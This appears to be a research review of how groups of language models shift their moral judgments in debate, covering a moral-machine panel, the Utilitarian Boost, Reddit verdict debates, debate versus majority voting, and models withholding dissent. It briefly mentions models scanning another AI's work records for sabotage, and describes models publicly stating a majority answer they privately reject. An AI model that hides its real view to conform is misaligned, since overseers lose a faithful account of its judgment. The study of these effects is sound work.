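The negative values for law are strange because they don't match the two published transcripts. The researchers follow the method in Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, where a negative value means that a model preferred to spare people who were crossing illegally. But in both transcripts, four of the five models first voted to spare the people crossing legally and gave the law as a reason. Qwen was the exception both times, and it is also the only model whose first votes have a positive value for law.

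*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models one at a time. Its value on law for Llama 3.3 70B was about +0.5, whereas the Groningen value for the same model is −0.565. The most likely explanation is that the Groningen analysis coded the attribute backwards. The values for relation to the car may also be reversed, since three of the four models in Takemoto's earlier study favoured pedestrians more strongly than people do, but neither transcript has enough information to confirm or rule this out.

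Reversing the sign for law changes the headline distances from 0.209 to 0.130 and from 0.315 to 0.236. The rise between the two distances is still 0.106, because the group's preference on law was already stronger than people's and then grew.

The correction matters more for the comparison with a typical member. In the published figures, the individual models' average distance from people rose from 0.277 to 0.313, an increase about a third as large as the headline one. Qwen accounted for all of that increase, going from 0.111 to 0.320, while the other four models moved closer to people by 0.007 on average. With the sign for law reversed, the average individual distance rises only from 0.225 to 0.234. On that reading, the debates left a typical model about as far from people as before and mainly removed the advantage of pooling five different sets of errors.

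### Who changed their votes

Qwen changed its vote between the start and the end in 34.4% of dilemmas, Llama in 26.6%, GPT-4.1 mini in 25.4%, DeepSeek in 12.1% and Grok in 10.1%. To separate the possible causes, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. (The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

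Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing position by 26.66, far more than any other factor measured. After the regression adjusted for this, GPT-4.1 mini had the highest odds of changing position, at 5.90 times Grok's, while Qwen's were only 2.76 times Grok's. Qwen changed often largely because it frequently started in the minority.

Based on this, the researchers propose a mechanism that could be called minority absorption. Models that start outside the majority give way to it, even when their own view was closer to people's, and the group settles on the majority's simpler rule. Grok, which rarely changed its position, then anchors the discussion. This explanation fits the species results quite well, since Grok saved the humans in every dilemma and the others joined it, but it fits the age results badly. Grok had by far the strongest preference for the young (0.571),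 and the group ended at less than half of that.

The odds ratio of 26.66 is also less informative than it looks, because it mostly restates that debates usually ended with every model on the majority's side. In those debates, every minority model changed its vote and no majority model did, whatever the reason. The ratio therefore can't distinguish models that switched because they were outnumbered from models that switched because of a better argument.

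It also cannot distinguish either from a model that corrected a vote that didn't match its own argument. In the second published transcript, a female executive is crossing on green ahead of the car and a male executive is crossing on red in the other lane. Qwen argued in its first message that it is "more just to spare the one acting responsibly", but then voted to drive on and kill the woman. Its vote had also contradicted its argument in the dilemma about the children and the elderly pedestrians. When Qwen later joined the models that favored saving the woman, its vote matched the argument it had made from the start.

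Takemoto noticed something similar in Google's PaLM 2, which sometimes chose to save the smaller group "because this will result in the death of fewer people". Such errors make a model look more moderate than it is. A model whose reasoning always favors saving the human, but which picks the wrong option in one dilemma out of five, has an AMCE of 0.6 on species, almost the same as the AMCE for people. Some of the "nuanced priors" that the debates removed could therefore have been noise, though two transcripts are far too few to tell how much.

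The same transcript is a counterexample to absorption. Qwen initially disagreed with the other four models. Llama then switched to Qwen's side on the grounds that swerving would be deliberate harm. DeepSeek followed, but Qwen had meanwhile joined the majority. After five rounds the panel was still split, three to two.

Longer messages also went with more changes, and the odds of a change were 5.22 times as high for each additional 100 words. The researchers take this as a sign that longer arguments persuade better, but it could equally be that hard dilemmas produce both longer messages and more changes of mind. The paper also doesn't make clear whose words the measure counts.

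### What a plain majority vote would have decided

The study lacks an important control because it reports no comparison between the group's decisions and a plain majority of the first votes, which is needed to find out what the debates added. It compares the decisions with the pooled first votes instead. A three-to-two split counts as three votes against two in the pooled votes, but becomes a single A or B in the group's decisions. As the earlier example of five voters showed, taking a majority sharpens preferences even when nobody talks.

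The researchers' tables contain enough data to estimate one, but the row showing how often each model's first vote matched the group's decision has to be excluded because it conflicts with their other figures. According to that row, GPT-4.1 mini's first vote matched in 95.9% of dilemmas. But the model changed its vote in 25.4% of dilemmas, and its last vote matched in 99.9%. With only two options, its first vote can't have matched in much more than 75%. Across all five models, the row also implies only 426 first votes against the group's decisions, although each of the 636 contested dilemmas must have produced at least one.

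The remaining rows are consistent with one another if they all refer to the full 1,000 dilemmas. The final votes include 76 against the group's decision, or about 1.4 for each of the 53 debates that never reached agreement. When five models disagree, a majority decision leaves one or two dissenters, so this average is consistent with the appendix's remark that such debates ended in a majority vote.

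By these rows, a plain vote without discussion would have produced the same decision in at least 817 of the 1,000 dilemmas. Models cast 1,116 first votes for the side that eventually lost, and then either joined the winning side or held out to the end. Only 933 first votes were in the initial minority. The two numbers would be equal if the first majority had always won. Each overturned four-to-one majority adds three to the difference, and each overturned three-to-two majority adds one. The difference is 183, so the debates overturned the first majority in at most 183 dilemmas.

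The researchers' figures for each contrast allow the same calculation:

| Contrast | Dilemmas | Most first majorities the debates can have overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 155 | 7 (5%) |
| Species | 175 | 14 (8%) |
| Gender | 155 | 28 (18%) |
| Age | 167 | 32 (19%) |
| Fitness | 153 | 38 (25%) |
| Social value | 195 | 64 (33%) |

The debates therefore changed the fewest decisions on species and number of lives, the two contrasts where the group came closest to an absolute rule. The group's AMCE on species, 0.953, corresponds to saving the human in about 171 of 175 dilemmas. If the debates overturned at most 14 majorities, the majority in the first vote must have saved the human in at least 157 dilemmas, which is an AMCE of about 0.79. The AMCE of the pooled first votes was 0.615. At least half of the rise on species would therefore have appeared without any debate, and the same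 is true of number of lives. This estimate is rough because it ignores the regression weights, which let some dilemmas count eight times as much as others, but the debates are unlikely to account for the whole rise.

Minority absorption can explain why the models' final votes became more alike, but not why the group decided differently from a simple majority vote. When the minority gives way to the majority, the group reaches the same decision a majority vote would have. The group's decision differed from that vote only in the dilemmas where the majority lost.

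Discussion had the largest effect on social value, where it overturned between 22 and 64 majorities. The models' preference for high-status people fell by half over the same debates. So the best evidence in this study that discussion changed the panel's decisions comes from a preference that became less extreme.

A proper check would need no new debates, because the program stores every model's vote in every round. Anyone with the records could count the first majorities directly and compute their AMCEs with the right weights.

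### Models that were already extreme

Individual models often have exaggerated preferences before any discussion with other models. Takemoto found that GPT-4 favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and law-abiding pedestrians over others, as people do, but more strongly. Takemoto suggested that this is because training often rewards confident predictions. The 52 models that Ahmad and Takemoto tested also often had preferences in the same direction as people's, but much stronger. In the Groningen panel, Grok's AMCE of 1.000 on species and DeepSeek's of 0.917 both come from their private first votes.

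The pooled votes resembled human votes on species partly because Llama's low value, 0.139, offset these two. That value is a little suspicious, since Ahmad and Takemoto got between 0.5 and 0.6 for 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The prompts differed, and the Groningen study had only 175 dilemmas about species, so any single model's value on species deserves some caution.

A panel's starting point also depends on which models are in it. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto compared 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance between a model's judgments and people's by about 21%, and that models that reason at length before answering are closer still. Assigned personas also change the starting point. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* found that telling GPT-4o it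 was a progressive person reversed its preference for high-status people, whereas no demographic group of human players reversed any of the nine preferences. Another panel might start closer to people's judgments or further away, so a debate that pulled it toward its own majority could change that distance quite differently.

### Compared with which people?

Todorov and colleagues decline to call the group's decisions morally worse, but they are less careful in using the terms "norm collapse" and "misaligned," which sound like moral judgments. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that the debates had made the models' ethics worse.

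The paper acknowledges that the human baseline comes from people who had not deliberated. Discussion might change people's answers, since Keshmirian and colleagues note that human groups show a Utilitarian Boost too. If that carried over to the car dilemmas, people's preference for saving more lives would rise above 0.651, and part of the models' rise from 0.715 to 0.909 would also occur in people.

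The researchers call the worsening significant in the abstract but report no statistical test of the difference between 0.209 and 0.315. The small error bars on the pooled votes were calculated as if the five models' answers to the same dilemma were independent observations. The experiment used one panel, one prompt and one run, and the prompt told the models to converge. Repeating it with several panels, the missing majority control and a check of the sign for law would take few resources. That should come before any test of roles or human feedback, because otherwise nobody will know how much shift there is for a safeguard to prevent.

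## Other evidence of moral shift in groups of models

We can't tell from the Groningen experiment how much of the panel's change came from discussion and how much from turning five votes into one decision. The experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues separates the two better. Its main groups consist of copies of a single model, so apart from random variation, no member starts with a minority view for the others to absorb. The copies also rate a harmful act from 1 to 7, so no majority vote can turn a mild preference into a rule. If ratings still rise in a group, the rise must have another cause.

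### The Utilitarian Boost in six models

The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated sacrificial dilemmas alone and, in separate runs, in groups of two and three. In one personal dilemma, a doctor considers poisoning a patient who plans to infect others with a deadly disease. In the impersonal version, the doctor would press a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life.

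The step from 1 to 2 on such a scale may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5, so averaging the ratings could mislead. The researchers instead used an ordinal regression, which assumes only that the ratings have an order. Its usual form is

log[P(rating > k) / P(rating ≤ k)] = βG + u − θₖ.

Here G is 1 for a rating given in a group and 0 for one given alone, u is the effect of the particular dilemma, and θₖ is the threshold for point k on the scale. Rating in a group multiplies the odds of a rating above any point k by e^β.

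Across all the dilemmas, β was 0.31, which multiplies those odds by 1.36. If a lone model rated the harm above 4 half the time, it would do so about 58% of the time in a group. In the personal dilemmas, β was 0.64, which would raise 50% to 65%. In the impersonal ones, it was −0.02, which is almost no effect.

Larger groups did not generally shift more. In the personal dilemmas, β was 0.74 for pairs and 0.55 for groups of three. GPT-4.1 was an exception, since its ratings rose only in groups of three or more. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a stronger effect of group size in a paper by Flint, Aiello and colleagues. Populations of the same model doing the same task could settle on opposite outcomes depending on the number of agents. If the same is true of moral questions, a safety test on pairs is a poor guide to what ten copies of a model would decide.

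The regression doesn't show where on the scale the shift happened, so some groups may have become more neutral. The ratings are also only a rough guide to the arguments behind them. When people scored about 1% of the models' output for how utilitarian it was, their scores correlated at 0.58 with the models' ratings.

### Three reasons for accepting more harm

A group can become more willing to sacrifice someone because it gives more weight to the people who would be saved, or because it gives less weight to the rule against killing. Keshmirian and colleagues used two instruments to distinguish these reasons.

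The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separately measures impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for all people, and instrumental harm, which is willingness to cause harm for the greater good. Someone who thinks strangers matter as much as family may still refuse to kill one person to save five.

The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* explains in detail, separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It needs four versions of each dilemma. Acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and a norm either forbids the action or demands it. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the probability of accepting the action is

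P(accept) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

The formula applies three steps in order. With probability C, consequences determine the answer, and here they favour acting. If they don't, norms determine it with probability N, and here they forbid acting. If neither does, the respondent prefers inaction with probability I and otherwise acts. The other versions use the same steps, but consequences or norms may favour the opposite response.

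Suppose a respondent starts with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5. The table shows what happens if C rises to 0.4, N falls to 0.2, or I falls to one third.

| Version of the dilemma | Start | Consequences matter more | Norms matter less | Less preference for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, more good than harm | 51% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Forbidden, more harm than good | 21% | 18% | 28% | 28% |
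| Demanded, more good than harm | 79% | 82% | 72% | 86% |
| Demanded, more harm than good | 49% | 42% | 42% | 56% |

The top row is the classic sacrificial dilemma, where the three changes look identical. In the second row, which matters most for safety, a group that cares more about consequences becomes less willing to cause pointless harm, while a group that cares less about norms becomes more willing.

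In the proceedings, Keshmirian and colleagues report that the models showed "diverse profiles", such as reduced sensitivity to norms in some groups and greater impartiality in others. The table lists their summary of each model and the size of its shift.

| Model | β | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by | Pattern in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | Favours the best outcome only within moral norms |
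| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | Readier to endorse acting when it brings the most benefit |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | Favours the best outcome even when it breaks a norm |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | Same as Qwen3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | Little change outside personal dilemmas |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | More focused on outcomes and on equal concern for everyone |

All six shifts point the same way, which is the best evidence that the Boost is real, though three of the models come from one developer. (They average 0.94, well above the pooled figures. The pooled regression has no term for which model gave a rating, and mixing raters with different habits tends to shrink a coefficient of this kind.)

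The patterns are less convincing as explanations of the Boost. Gemma 3 had by far the largest shift, and the personal dilemmas are about breaking the norm against killing. Yet its pattern on the CNI dilemmas is to favour the best outcome only when doing so breaks no norm. Either the model behaves differently on the two sets of dilemmas, or the patterns are too noisy to explain the Boost. Differences in training presumably account for some of the variety between models, but nobody has traced a pattern to a particular training method. Because the patterns vary, a safeguard that reminded every group of the rule against killing might help with Llama 3.3 and do little for GPT-4.1.

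The size and even the direction of the shift also depended on which models and which assigned moral views the team combined.

### Do groups of people shift too?

The idea for the model experiment came from research on people. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports an experiment, also published as a journal article in 2022, with 73 people in 16 groups. Participants first rated 16 scenarios alone. The groups then discussed eight of the scenarios for three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, participants rated all 16 alone again. Half the scenarios were classic sacrificial dilemmas and half were closer to ordinary life. In one example, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

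The groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the members' private ratings, both beforehand (β = 0.37) and afterwards (β = 0.36). So people agreed to a verdict as a group but did not keep it when they rated privately again.

This pattern let Keshmirian compare three explanations. If people wanted to look virtuous, groups should have become less utilitarian, because people tend to trust those who refuse to sacrifice anyone. If good arguments had persuaded them, the change should have lasted. She prefers the third explanation, that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a norm. A second experiment, held online, found the Boost again and found that anxiety fell during the discussion. But anxiety stayed lower afterwards, when people answered alone. If lower anxiety made people more utilitarian, their later private ratings should have stayed higher too. Compromising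 to reach agreement would also explain why the change disappeared in private, without assuming that stress played a role.

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It used the CNI model to compare people alone with people in groups, and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences but no less sensitive to norms and no more inclined to act. If groups found it easier to break norms, their sensitivity to norms should have fallen. Based on these results, human groups would resemble the "consequences matter more" column above, and should be less willing than individuals to accept harm that does no net good. This kind of Boost is more reassuring than the one Llama 3.3 shows.

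Keshmirian and colleagues' claim that human groups "reliably" show the Boost is too strong. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar reports two preregistered studies that found evidence against it. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then together, then alone again. They rated how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options were. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required, as though members were settling on what everyone could accept. Judgments also moved toward the majority view in each group, and this time the discussion changed what people thought afterwards.

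Germar's result suggests a problem with the model experiment, which mainly measured how acceptable the harmful act was. If a group of models becomes more tolerant of every option, its rating of the harmful act will rise even without a stronger preference for the greater good. The flat result on impersonal dilemmas counts somewhat against this explanation, because general tolerance should raise those ratings too, unless they were already high. Asking each group to rate the refusal to harm as well would settle the matter with little extra work.

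The final ratings are also not directly comparable with those from people. People rated the scenarios privately, away from the pressure to agree. Each copy of a model also gives its final rating privately, but with the entire conversation still in its input. Giving the dilemma to a fresh copy would be a fairer comparison, but that copy would have no record of the discussion, so this would only repeat the solo condition. It may not be possible to tell from this design whether a discussion has changed a model's mind in the human sense.

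### A thousand everyday quarrels

Sacrificial dilemmas are common in textbooks, so they probably appear many times in models' training data, but people rarely face them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Reddit posts, which are more like what people ask chatbots about. They collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025, probably too recent for the models' training data, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. A model had to respond to each post by blaming the post's author, someone else, everyone or nobody, or by asking for more information.

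The debaters were GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models were instructed to make finding the correct verdict their first priority and not to change a verdict merely to reach consensus. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The results below are from debates in which two models answered simultaneously.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
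|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. They reached a late agreement in 290, so in at least 284 of those the agreed verdict was GPT-4.1's first one. GPT-4.1 was also more one-sided at the start, clearing the author and blaming someone else in 84.9% of the posts, compared with 50.9% for Gemini, an average of 68%. From these figures, at least 81% of the verdicts they agreed on must have cleared the author, which is extremization in the weak sense. Leaving the unresolved posts out of the starting average does not change the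 direction of the shift.

When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 no longer held to its own verdict. With Claude first and GPT-4.1 second, almost 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. With the order reversed, only 40% did, compared with 66% when neither model saw the other's verdict. Claude seems to have disagreed more often after reading GPT-4.1's answer, for unclear reasons. With all three models in the debate, GPT-4.1 steered over 70% of posts toward clearing the author when it spoke first and Claude third, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

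To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen modelled the chance that a model picks verdict v from the score

s(v) = θ + φ + α·L + γ₁n₁ + γ₂n₂.

θ is the model's general fondness for that verdict and φ is the pull of the particular post. L is 1 if v was the model's own last verdict and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. The numbers n₁ and n₂ count how often v has appeared in earlier rounds and in the current round, so the γ terms measure conformity. The table converts the estimates into multipliers of the odds of choosing v.

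| Model | Own last verdict | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Another model's verdict in the current round influences GPT-4.1 slightly more than its own last verdict does, but the same verdict from the round before has almost no effect. For DeepSeek, which the researchers added in a later set of debates, the odds of choosing a verdict fell by half when another model had just given it. A panel designer who had seen only simultaneous debates would think GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek were equally independent.

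The models' reasons converged too. A separate model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or constructive dialogue. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% when an initial disagreement ended in consensus, and by 6% to 17% when it didn't. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty after changing their verdicts. GPT-4.1's reasons may have persuaded them, but a model that switches for any other cause also has to justify its new verdict, and the easiest justifications to find are in the other model's explanation.

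These verdicts have no scale from mild to extreme, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. The debates are therefore better evidence about which models give way than about which moral direction groups move in. The three main models also lacked the extended reasoning of newer models.

### Instructions to agree or to win

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also changed the goals in the instructions for simultaneous debates. Removing the goals did not affect how often models changed their verdicts. With a "balanced" version that gave consensus the same weight as correctness, all the models revised their verdicts more often, GPT-4.1 most of all, but they did not agree more often. Evidently, models sometimes changed their verdicts and still disagreed.

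In an "adversarial" version, each model was instructed to prioritize convincing its opponent. The models revised their positions less often, and the consensus rate dropped significantly. Instructions can therefore preserve disagreement, but these did so by making every participant harder to persuade. A single dissenter in an otherwise open-minded group might have quite a different effect. Instructions also don't erase the differences between models, since GPT-4.1 remained less flexible than the other two under every version.

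Telling the models to emphasise empathy and understanding increased their use of that value by 20% to 40%, but the pattern of revisions and agreements stayed much the same. Changing which values a model appeals to is apparently easier than changing how readily it revises its position. This is a concern for moral-view roles, because a model can adopt a role's vocabulary without defending the role's view any more firmly.

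### Why some groups move and others stay put

GPT-4.1, which took part in both experiments, almost never changed its verdict in simultaneous debates about Reddit posts, yet its ratings of direct harm rose in groups of three or more. One possible reason for the difference is the answer format. A rating can rise one point at a time, as in the wartime dialogue where two copies went from 2 to 5, but a verdict about who is at fault has no intermediate values, so a model can soften its view considerably without changing its verdict.

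Speaking order could also help explain the shift. In that dialogue, each copy read the latest rating before giving its own, and GPT-4.1 conformed most strongly in the Reddit debates under the same condition. Conformity can explain why no copy lowered the ratings after the first small rise, but not why they rose at all.

Starting positions also matter. Copies of one model start with nearly the same position, so they have little to compromise over, and any tendency they share can move them all in the same direction. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment started further apart and mostly converged near the middle. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee moderation, since Fadel and colleagues' evenly balanced groups still drifted toward the extremes.

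These studies' models, topics and instructions all differ, so they don't establish any of the explanations. A direct test would have three copies of GPT-4.1 work through the personal dilemmas twice, once speaking in turn and once answering simultaneously, with everything else the same. If the Boost shrank in the simultaneous version, changing the speaking order would be a simpler safeguard than assigning roles or adding a human reviewer.

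## What deliberation adds beyond independent votes

The Groningen proposal aims to prevent extremization while keeping the benefits of collective reasoning, so anyone testing it needs to know what those benefits are. There are three possible benefits. Combining several independent answers cancels out some of their errors, which requires no discussion. Exchanging reasons may correct members who were wrong. Discussion may also raise considerations that no member would have raised alone. Most of the evidence comes from questions with a known answer, where researchers can count errors.

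### Debate against a plain vote

Du and colleagues (2023) reported that debate among copies of a model produced more correct answers than either a single copy or a majority vote among copies. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) dispute that debate does better than voting in *Debate or Vote*. They gave seven sets of test questions to five copies of a small model and compared a majority vote on the first answers with two, three and five rounds of debate under three protocols.

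| Average accuracy over the seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Worst debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The best debates lasted two rounds, and longer ones under the same protocols did worse. Debate did beat voting on some individual tests, usually by less than three percentage points. In the test closest to a value judgment, models chose which of two texts was more helpful or less harmful. Every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this test doesn't show whether debate or voting is better for such judgments.

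Choi and colleagues suspect that faulty marking produced some of the early results. On a set of school maths problems, they first extracted the models' final answers the same way Du and colleagues had, and debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. They then told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format so that a program could find it reliably. With this change, voting beat debate by 94% to 89%.

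### Why more rounds may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simplified mathematical model of debate. A copy's belief consists of weights on the possible answers, and the copy picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. In every round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each member, itself included, who gave that answer:

p′ = (w + k) / (W + n).

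Here w is the weight on the right answer, W is the total weight, k is the number of right answers among the n that the copy reads, and p′ is the copy's new probability of answering correctly.

Suppose five identical copies each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, and adding the five answers to each copy's weights leaves the probability at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6. If four are right, each copy's probability rises to 0.7, and if two are right, it falls to 0.5. The average over all possible outcomes is exactly 0.6. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

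Debate makes the group's vote slightly less accurate, even though the average copy is as accurate as before. A majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. The same calculation gives 66.7% if the copies debate for one round before voting. After debating, all five copies have read the same set of answers, which may be better or worse than usual by chance, so their errors cancel out less well.

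The theorem relies on a mathematical model in which each copy counts answers and ignores the reasons behind them, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. This leaves out most of what people hope for from a debate, and it means the theorem can't show that reasons never matter. The experiments also fit the theorem only roughly. Average accuracy on commonsense questions stayed nearly level over five rounds, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen was right 81% of the time, while the five copies apparently averaged 54% after their first exchange, which is much worse than neutral.

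Only some roles would break the theorem's conditions. If the copies start with different opinions, their individual beliefs move toward one another, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale as long as every copy reads all the others and all hold their opinions equally firmly. A role that makes one member hold its opinion more firmly shifts the average, because the others move toward that member, whether or not it is right. Accuracy should rise only if something favours the right answer, such as a member that can recognise a valid argument or a person who supplies a reliable fact that none of the copies had.

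To find out how large that gain could be, Choi and colleagues fixed each correct answer once a copy gave it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, against 50% in an ordinary debate. This method works only when the correct answers are already known. When copies instead kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, the seven-test average after two rounds rose from 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. Occupational roles made little difference. On professional medicine, a panel with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions out of 272. On maths problems, a panel with roles lost accuracy by debating.

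In 2025, Hu and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite theorem, that debate can beat voting if at least one member starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems cover different conditions, and they built a system to exploit those that favour debate. A leader model answers alone, and consults a critic and then a supporter only if the probabilities of its own words indicate low confidence. On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for a debate among three copies. The lead over voting is only four problems, and the clearer gain is that the leader system generated about a fifth as much text. The proof of improvement also assumes that seeing a correct response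 makes the leader more likely to be right, which is still in doubt.

### When discussion does correct errors

Exchanging reasons is most likely to help on logic puzzles, because a member who is right can show the others why. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three models of different strength proposed a full solution, discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers after each discussion. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

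Voting was a weak baseline here. Before the debate, the average member solved 35% of the four-character puzzles, twice the group's rate, presumably because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. After the debate, the average member solved 77%, so the gain doesn't come only from the supervisor model that broke ties. However, none of the six controlled comparisons gave a lone model the same character-by-character review, so some of the improvement may come from working through the puzzle again more carefully, not from anything the other members wrote.

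Even when arguments could be checked, models that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ended up right in only 3.6% in one of the teams. Models that started in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. A second full pass through the puzzle made no significant difference to accuracy, but early disagreement with no clear majority was associated with better final answers.

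Most questions can't be settled by a proof. For these, the best evidence that discussion helps comes from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026). Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered privately, then chatted for up to ten rounds in messages that averaged seven words. They were told to try to reach consensus. They estimated how many disks were in a jar, rated scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of another AI's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. In all four tasks, the agreed answer was closer to the truth than the average of their three initial answers. In the jar task, seeing one another's numbers without talking also helped, but less than talking did.

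The World Cup forecasts covered 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches. The average of four consensus forecasts beat the average of twelve independent ones in 31 of the 44 events. The consensus forecasts also did not differ significantly from prices on Polymarket, a betting market, even though the models had no search tool and their training data ended about a year or more before the tournament.

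Groups made of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in either of the two tasks where the researchers tried them. In three of the four tasks, one model on its own beat the mixed group. The best model was Google's for the jars and the football but Anthropic's for the papers, so a panel designer could not have known in advance which one to trust.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from one another. As with other averaged forecasts, moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 could have improved the score without any new information. The sabotage task has a similar problem. The models flagged none of the harmless records, so the researchers analysed only the 25 that contained sabotage, where any rise in suspicion counts as an improvement. It is somewhat reassuring that the highest average suspicion of a harmless record rose only from 2.7 to 2.8 out of 10. Still,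 part of the benefit in these tasks could come from making the judgments more extreme. Comparing the consensus with an average that a formula had made more extreme would settle this.

### Dissent that members keep to themselves

A correct minority can't persuade anyone if it stays silent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, compared what models stated in a discussion with what they answered in a separate query they were told nobody else would see. Their account uses three rates. The withholding rate c is how often a member who privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalization rate a is how often a member who does so also gives that answer in private. The net correction rate γ is how much more often members who meet dissent switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

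Suppose almost everyone is wrong and a small minority is right. Each round multiplies the minority by

Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, a withholding rate of 0.4 gives 1.16, so the minority grows by 16% a round and can eventually win. A withholding rate of 0.7 gives 0.83, and the minority dies out. The two effects balance at the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a),

which is about 0.55 in this case.

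To test this, they gave nine models a task like the job-candidate experiment that Sunstein describes, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling their clues. Instructions to value cohesion increased withholding. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion improved on an initial vote. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks and was unclear on the third. In a follow-up with four models, forcing members to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forbidding withholding raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

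Telling models to speak honestly is therefore not enough if they also adopt the majority's answer privately. Models with extended reasoning did this more readily, and they mostly shared clues that supported their own answer. Turning extended reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. But members could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so reasoning may be less harmful when they can argue freely.

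γ has no meaning without a right answer, but researchers could still measure c and a in a moral debate. Querying Qwen privately after it switched in the Groningen transcript would help show whether it was persuaded or just gave in to the majority, although Mansuri and colleagues caution that a private answer isn't necessarily what a model believes. The Groningen instruction to converge also resembles their cohesion instruction, which is some reason to suspect withholding in the Groningen debate.

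### Benefits without an answer key

In a moral dilemma, combining independent votes mostly cancels out slips, such as misreading who has the green light or voting against one's own argument. Discussion can also correct these slips and expose inconsistencies, but no one can score the final verdict as right. Probably the best reason to have models discuss a dilemma is that they consider a wider range of considerations, which is useful even without a known correct answer.

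Five private answers already contain more reasons than a single answer does, so a count of the reasons discussion adds should include only those that appear in none of the five. In the dilemma about the children and the elderly pedestrians, Qwen's point that children bear less responsibility would qualify. It changed no votes, however, and a useful count would also record whether anyone responded to it.

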